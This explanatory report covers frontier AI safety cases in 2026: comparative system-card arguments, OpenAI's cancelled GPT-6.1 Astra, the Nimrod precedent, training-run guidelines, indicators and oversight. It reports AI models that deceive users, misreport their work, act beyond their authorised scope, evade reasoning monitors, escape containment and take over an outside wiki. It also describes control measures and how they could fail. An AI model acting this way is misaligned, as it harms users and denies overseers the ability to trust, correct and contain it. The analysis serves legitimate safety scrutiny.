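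Developers publish a system card with each new model, much more often than they publish a full risk report, so Anthropic often argues by comparing the new model with another of its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier of capability beyond the company's most capable model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues similarly that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, that Fable 5 had very low alignment risk, and that tests of Opus 5 found no new alignment problem of concern.

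Relying on an earlier model's assessment saves a lot of work, and is sound if that assessment was right and the tests would have found any important difference between the models. But an error in the earlier assessment carries over to every model that depends on it. Anthropic published the Opus 5 card on 24 July, with a rating of very low but higher than for models before Mythos Preview, as thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5*. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its general rating for misalignment to "low". A reader of the card would have to work out whether the change also applied to Opus 5.

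Ratings in words are also easy to misstate. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which gave the alignment risk as "low" where the detailed section gave it as "very low". The difference between those two ratings was one of the main findings of the August report.

Arguments from comparison and inability are no longer enough to address misuse of frontier models, so Anthropic relies on safeguards. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable is available for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has different safeguards. Anthropic can therefore argue that ordinary users cannot get dangerous help, but only as long as Fable's safeguards work and only the intended users have access to Mythos. By September, interpretability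 had become a regular part of Anthropic's alignment assessments, as the evidence of test awareness in Claude Opus 5.5 shows. Anthropic uses it mostly to judge how far to trust its behavioural tests.

OpenAI could not use an inability argument for GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills either. Its safety overview rates the model Critical because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The argument for release therefore rests on stronger protections and restricted access. Axios reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI delayed the release to add safety testing and limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

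The argument also uses observed behaviour, since Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's broader tests. A lower rate of violations does not by itself show that a model will do less harm. If a new model breaks the rules half as often but each violation can do ten times as much damage, the expected harm is five times higher.

The evidence from Astra's written reasoning is weaker still, because OpenAI admits that the model could evade its monitors when told to. *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports, however, that the company looked for one especially worrying behavior, concealing reasoning inside text that seems to be about something else, and found no evidence of it.

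OpenAI (2026) has kept updating Astra's system card since release. On 22 September it corrected health results that a misconfigured test had distorted, and noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. In a safety case this would count as a change of context, and a reviewer would want to know which of the original tests still apply to always-on agents.

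### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the *Wall Street Journal*, which thezvi quotes. The new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users honestly what it had or had not done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization": it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

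Both reasons came from internal tests of behaviour. Tests support this kind of decision best, because OpenAI only had to refute a claim of good behaviour, not establish one. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra also made the decision easier. OpenAI had to agree only that a new model should not be worse than the one customers already had, without settling how much deception is acceptable in absolute terms.

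The decision was separate from OpenAI's pause in training that month, which followed an escape by a different model.

It is less clear how much OpenAI gave up by refusing. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described the refusal as normal business, since the model would not have been good for users. An assistant that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a safety risk, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to refuse. The decision would be harder for a model that customers would love but whose safety argument had a gap.

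OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6. If a later version passes the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, OpenAI will need to show that training removed the deception rather than taught the model to deceive only in situations the tests don't cover.

Anthropic's Model 2 is a less clear example. The company does not plan to release it, and thezvi suggests this may be because it is too dangerous, could help competitors, or is specialised for Anthropic's internal work.

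### How close the documents come to a safety case

The table compares the main documents. The gaps in the last column are ones that the developers disclosed themselves.

| Document | Main claim | Main evidence | Outside review | Disclosed gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on Opus 4 (2025) | Sabotage risk is very low but not negligible | Limited ability, alignment audit, monitoring | METR, with access to unredacted text | Doubtful elicitation, incomplete monitoring |
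| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 (2026) | Sabotage risk is very low but not negligible | Earlier models, alignment audit, inability to undermine the audit | METR, on two versions | Unauthorised emails and collection of tokens |
| Risk Report, section on AI research (February 2026) | Automated research poses little catastrophic risk | Included a staff survey | METR found the support inadequate | Covers only Opus 4.6 and weaker models |
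| Risk update on Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Alignment risk is very low, but higher than before | Tests, interpretability, monitored internal use | METR's reviews of Opus 4.6 do not cover it | Red team attacked only part of the monitoring |
| Risk Report (August 2026) | Misalignment risk is low | Weak covert capabilities, tests, safeguards | The Trust had requested none when thezvi wrote | Training errors, filter gap, possible hidden abilities |
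| Safety overview and system card for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Strengthened protections allow release | Safeguards, restricted access, behaviour compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI ran some tests | Model can evade monitors of its reasoning |

The pilot report comes closest to a full safety case. It has a top claim, supporting claims, evidence for each, answers to the main defeaters and a clear statement of which models it covers. Anthropic argues in it that the risk is very low but does not say how low the risk would have to be to count as "safe enough". The report on Opus 4.6 has the same strengths and also lacks this standard.

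The February section on AI research is structured as a safety case, but METR judged that its evidence does not support its conclusion. The Mythos Preview update falls short mainly because the worst behaviour emerged in a setting that the tests before internal use had hardly covered. The August report has the clearest logical structure, but it covers several models and many uses, so nobody could use it alone to decide whether to release a particular model to particular customers.

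The system cards are further from being safety cases than the pilot is. They contain far more test results, but often don't explain why those results make a release acceptable. In September, OpenAI acknowledged that it was still building towards safety cases, which it called "an aspirational north star".

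## Reviewing a safety case and keeping it valid

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. The Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Haddon-Cave concluded in his review that a competent safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

### How the Nimrod safety case failed

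BAE Systems wrote the safety case with the ministry's Nimrod team, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *The Nimrod Review*). The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000 (*Normalisation of Deviance*, London Review of Books). Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish".

Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). Like any long run of passed tests, those 30 years were weak evidence against a rare fault. Earlier incidents should also have worried people, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*.

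The assumption that the aircraft was safe shaped how the authors worked. Haddon-Cave called the safety case an "archaeological" exercise, in which they dug up old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe instead of analysing it afresh and looking for gaps. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* also recounts his complaint that the ministry had "outsourced its thinking". Having an author, a customer and an independent adviser should have given three chances to catch a mistake, but it gave far fewer because all three could share the same assumption.

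Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, thinks the method itself encourages this mistake. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that asking engineers to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what you already believe. She wants them to look for ways the system could be unsafe. An engineer working out how a fire might start will notice a hot pipe next to a fuel joint, but one collecting proof of safety may miss it after finding a certificate for each part. Defeaters are supposed to prevent this, but an author can list only the doubts that are easy to answer.

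Leveson has also drawn attention to a different approach, the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which demands documentary proof that each submarine meets specific requirements, mainly to prevent flooding. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years, but has not lost a certified submarine since the programme began. Submarines improved in other ways too, but this record is stronger evidence than Sujan and colleagues found for safety cases in any industry. However, SUBSAFE works because engineers know what makes a submarine flood, and nobody has a comparable list of requirements for a frontier model.

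The British government kept safety cases after Haddon-Cave's review. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations and set up the Authority in 2010, but rejected his proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases". Anthropic's name "Risk Report" is closer to that proposal.

### Greenblatt's objections

In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that companies can produce adequate safety cases in time for AI systems that outperform top human experts. To show with high assurance that such a system is safe, its developer would have to protect the weights from the world's most capable governments. Greenblatt thinks no company is likely to manage this within four years, particularly without severely reducing its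 own productivity.

The developer would also have to deal with scheming. Greenblatt expects that known methods won't be enough to rule it out, and he thinks other ways of reducing the risk are unlikely to be good enough if there is little time. He expects other kinds of misalignment to be much easier to handle. Developments in 2026 mostly support his view of scheming, because newer models recognise more tests and GPT-6 Astra reveals less of its reasoning.

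His other objection, which resembles Leveson's, is that trying to write a safety case would have "bad epistemic effects on researchers", because it would put them in the position of arguing that a model is safe. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes this remark alongside several views in favour. Lucas Texeira and colleagues, for example, expect safety cases to help basic researchers, applied scientists and policymakers work together, because all of them can use the same document. Buhl and colleagues value the method's flexibility but acknowledge the criticism that it can give a false sense of assurance.

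Supporters also argue that a company that had to demonstrate low risk before proceeding would invest more in safety research, and that its competitors would have less reason to race. Greenblatt is sceptical about this too, and thinks even safety cases with a less demanding standard would have a fairly small effect on companies, especially the less responsible ones. The supporters' argument assumes that someone can reject a bad safety case and make the company stop. If the company can approve its own case, it has an incentive to write a persuasive one, which is what worries Greenblatt.

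AI safety cases also have to account for adversaries, who can adapt to the safety argument in a way that a hazard such as a fuel leak cannot. An attacker who reads a published safety case may learn which defences to avoid, and a scheming model may learn which tests it has to pass. Developers therefore have good reason to keep some details from the public, but reviewers still need to see them.

One remedy for biased authors is to assign someone else to argue that the system is unsafe. OpenAI proposed this in September 2026.

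### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September, eight days after one of its agents reached a public chatbot during training, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The guidelines cover only this kind of training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they do not cover a model's deployment inside or outside the company.

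OpenAI wants the written case to cover how staff train the model to behave well, contain it and monitor it. Staff and AI agents should check the training tasks for flaws that would reward cheating. They should also measure how often the model recognises tests, and set a level at which the run must stop. Automated graders must not see the model's chain of thought, so that training does not reward harmless-looking reasoning.

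Red teams should test the containment by attacking it with versions of the model saved during training. OpenAI also wants to store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can edit later. This would prevent tampering with stored records, but it wouldn't stop an agent that finds a way to falsify an entry before the system stores it.

The run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. That rule alone would not have paused the run on 20 September, because staff acknowledged that day's alert promptly.

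*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the review process. After the authors finish the safety case, a colleague looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, which includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the training run. The leaders in charge of the run are accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and their performance reviews reflect this.

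The dissenting report responds directly to Leveson and Greenblatt by making one person responsible for looking for danger. It will work best if that person comes from another team, has enough time and can see everything the authors saw. A dissenter who wants the run to go ahead may find only small problems.

Giving each reviewer a veto should also help, provided the reviewers think independently. If each of three reviewers has an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one will spot it 87.5% of the time. That figure could be only 50% if all three rely on the same misleading summary.

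OpenAI's management structure may weaken that independence. In July 2026, the company put its safety teams, including the head of safety systems, under a vice president responsible for both research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). It wanted to give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, but a safety head who vetoes a run may now have to block their own manager's plans.

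Under the guidelines, OpenAI's oversight bodies can read the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is valid. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, staff must start a prepared plan to pause every affected run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, staff should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model, for instance to write training data or grade another model, so that they can undo its influence. They need to do this because stopping the misaligned model does not correct a second model that learned from it.

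After a serious incident, researchers should look for the cause in the training, for example by removing part of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. OpenAI wants to publish the findings and tell affected outsiders as soon as possible. In July, the outside investigators could not examine the training, so this would be a considerable improvement.

### What was in force by November

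In September, OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice. On 9 November, it announced Control Room, a system that can stop a research job within 35 seconds. Each job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request, as Raj reports. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* described this refusal rule as already covering frontier research and due to reach other research within days. If OpenAI kept to its schedule, that description would have been out of date a week and a half after the announcement.

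Each job that runs agents needs a link to an approved safety case, which makes it harder for a researcher to start unreviewed work. But if many jobs share one safety case, someone still has to check that each job stays within the case's assumptions. For example, a case written for agents without internet access would not cover a job that gives them access.

In its post of 18 November, OpenAI also described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches customers. During research, the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it is less sure how the model will behave. As the model gains access to real systems, the safety argument has to depend more on the model's alignment. OpenAI monitors all internal use of frontier models that have tools, and admits that its new requirements slow releases.

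### What outsiders and departing staff doubt

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks OpenAI would be far safer if it fully implemented the guidelines, but he does not think they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. As with Anthropic's list of pathways, he worries about relying on a list of named risks. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management could not approve a run alone. And he wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That would give the company more near misses to learn from before a failure it could not reverse.

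David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He argues that the company's rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, and that once AI agents act on their own, it cannot keep solving problems as they appear. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations and busy airports, with backup systems so that one person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster. He blames the culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

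Robinson's criticism applies to the guidelines because a hurried company can follow every step in them without taking any of them seriously. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser too. *The New York Times* found evidence of time pressure at OpenAI, in a report that DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Months before the July break-in, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. A company spokesman said that OpenAI takes such reports seriously but needs to improve its security practices faster.

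A dissenting report also depends on someone feeling free to write it. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped write *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. According to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, OpenAI accused the three of sharing sensitive information, including with an outside review group, without following the proper procedures. The researchers said they had acted within their responsibilities and warned in an open letter that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking up.

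Financial Express reports in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* that OpenAI says it did not dismiss the researchers for raising concerns, and that its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described. Outsiders cannot judge who is right. But even if OpenAI is, a colleague who has to write the next dissenting report may be more cautious about what to say and whom to consult.

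### Indicators that trigger a new assessment

A good safety case can become wrong if conditions change after it is written. Users may find better tools, attackers may learn new techniques, or staff may switch off a safeguard. In most industries, engineers write the case before a system enters service and then revise it by hand, which is slow and expensive.

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes software that does part of this work, using two methods borrowed from makers of self-driving cars. The first puts the argument in a form that a computer can check for inconsistencies, such as a test result that belongs to an old version of the model. The second attaches safety performance indicators to the claims. Each indicator is a measurement with a limit, and if the measurement passes that limit, the software alerts the developer and marks every claim that depends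 on it. People then decide whether to revise the case, restrict the model or withdraw it.

Cârlan and colleagues apply the idea to the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. Suppose a model solves 20% of the hacking puzzles, while apprentices solve 40%. The developer could repeat the test whenever someone publishes a better tool for the model, and set the indicator's limit at 30%. If a new tool raised the score to 32%, the developer would have to reassess the argument while the model was still below the apprentices' level.

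Simple indicators may be the most useful. A daily check that Anthropic's biological and chemical filters were running would have revealed the gap in them much sooner. This kind of indicator requires only that the safety case state clearly which safeguard it depends on, and can be used without understanding the model.

But a threat left out of the safety case has no indicator, and Cârlan and colleagues acknowledge that a correct original argument matters most for severe risks. A model that behaves well because it detects that it is being observed could also keep every indicator within its limit. If the first failure would be irreversible, an indicator that counts failures is useless, and the developer needs one that responds to an earlier sign, such as attempts to get past a safeguard.

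The developer also has to recognise an event as relevant and report it. In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing regular reports on unauthorised behaviour by its models. It had already known that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, but had not disclosed the takeover because it did not consider it a security incident. It acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The takeover should have counted as a defeater for any safety case that assumed agents could not reach outside websites, whether or not it was classed as a security incident.

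### A running estimate of misuse risk

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show how an indicator could measure risk directly. They imagine a developer whose AI assistant could help people cause serious harm if its safeguards failed. The developer claims that getting past the safeguards takes so much effort that few people would succeed, rather than that the assistant lacks the ability to help them.

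A red team first tries to obtain dangerous help from the assistant, and the developer measures how much effort this takes. The developer then puts the result into an "uplift model", which estimates how much the assistant increases the harm that people manage to cause. In a simplified version, the added harm each year is

*N* × *f* × (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *H*.

*N* is the number of people who try each year, and *f* is the share of them who are willing and able to put in the effort needed to defeat the safeguards. *P*₁ is a person's chance of causing the harm with the assistant's full help, *P*₀ is the chance without it, and *H* is the number of deaths if they succeed.

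Suppose that 1,000 people try each year and that each success kills 1,000 people. The assistant's full help would raise each person's chance of success from one in 100,000 to ten in 100,000. Without safeguards, *f* is 1 and the assistant adds 90 expected deaths a year. If defeating the safeguards takes so long that only a tenth of these people persist, the assistant adds nine.

The developer keeps the red team working after release. If a new technique makes the safeguards easier to defeat, so that half of the people would persist, the estimate rises to 45 deaths a year. The developer can see this before anyone has caused harm and can repair the safeguards. The lapse adds about 0.7 expected deaths if the repair takes a week, and 18 if it takes six months. The safety case therefore needs evidence about how quickly the developer responds as well as how strong the safeguards are.

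This approach ties a measurement to the decision it is supposed to inform, which a table of test scores rarely does. However, several of the numbers are hard to estimate. Nobody has a good count of the people who would attempt a very rare crime, and a red team may be less skilled or less patient than the most dangerous attackers. One attacker can also share a technique with many others, which makes *f* jump.

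A similar estimate for scheming would be harder to build. A developer can pay people to attack its safeguards and measure how long they take, but it has no comparable way to measure how close a model is to acting against the developer.

### Who decides that a safety case is good enough

At present, the developer usually decides. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are adequate, but management made the final decision under the company's 2025 framework, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, sits above management. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), by critics of the company's restructuring, says the committee can supposedly halt a release and calls the July break-in the most significant test of this arrangement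 so far. A board can ask whether management is hurrying, but it depends on management for most of what it knows about the model.

Outside evaluators can reduce that dependence. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations, Transluce and Goodfire, for a first set of assessments meant to complement its safety cases. Apollo is sending a team of six to work inside the company for four months, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, explains. The team will assess four claims:

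- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Together, these claims outline a trustworthiness argument, with a control argument as a backup. Goodfire will monitor training runs by examining the models' internals, so its evidence might fail for different reasons than Apollo's.

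OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the removals affect what readers can conclude. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. These terms are better than having no outside review, and they let readers see where evidence is missing. But the evaluators have no veto, and thezvi points out that the terms fall short of the employee-level access for evaluators that Sam Altman promised in September.

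Laws add some duties without giving regulators the role they have in the nuclear industry. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the most serious risks. Companies can sign the Act's code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, a company sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. It must update the report if it has reason to think something has seriously undermined the justification. This is close to a legal duty to write a safety case and keep it valid, but the company can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to agree.

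California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model and report serious incidents to the state. Outsiders can check what developers publish, but the law does not require anyone to approve it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices match both laws. The framework's risk process applies to models in public use, but only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the concern is that a model might get around its overseers. The July break-in came from internal testing, mostly by an unreleased model.

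Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for an emergency order to stop the development of ChatGPT until a third party approves its safeguards, according to thezvi, who is unsure whether the lawsuit has merit. OpenAI said it was open to working with states on industry-wide rules.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also intend to set up their own safety standards organisation by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Common standards would help reviewers, who now have to work out what each company means by words such as "low" or "critical". They would also let a cautious company take more time without wondering whether its rivals were skipping the same checks. But the founders will be the companies under review, so the organisation's usefulness will depend largely on whether it can reject a safety case and what happens if it does.

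OpenAI wants the United States to lead work on international safety standards, but says that these would not automatically create licences or compulsory reviews before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Around the start of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed that companies should have to prove their safeguards are adequate each time their models are about to cross an agreed capability level. For the first level, the proof would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

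OpenAI favours setting the levels using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.
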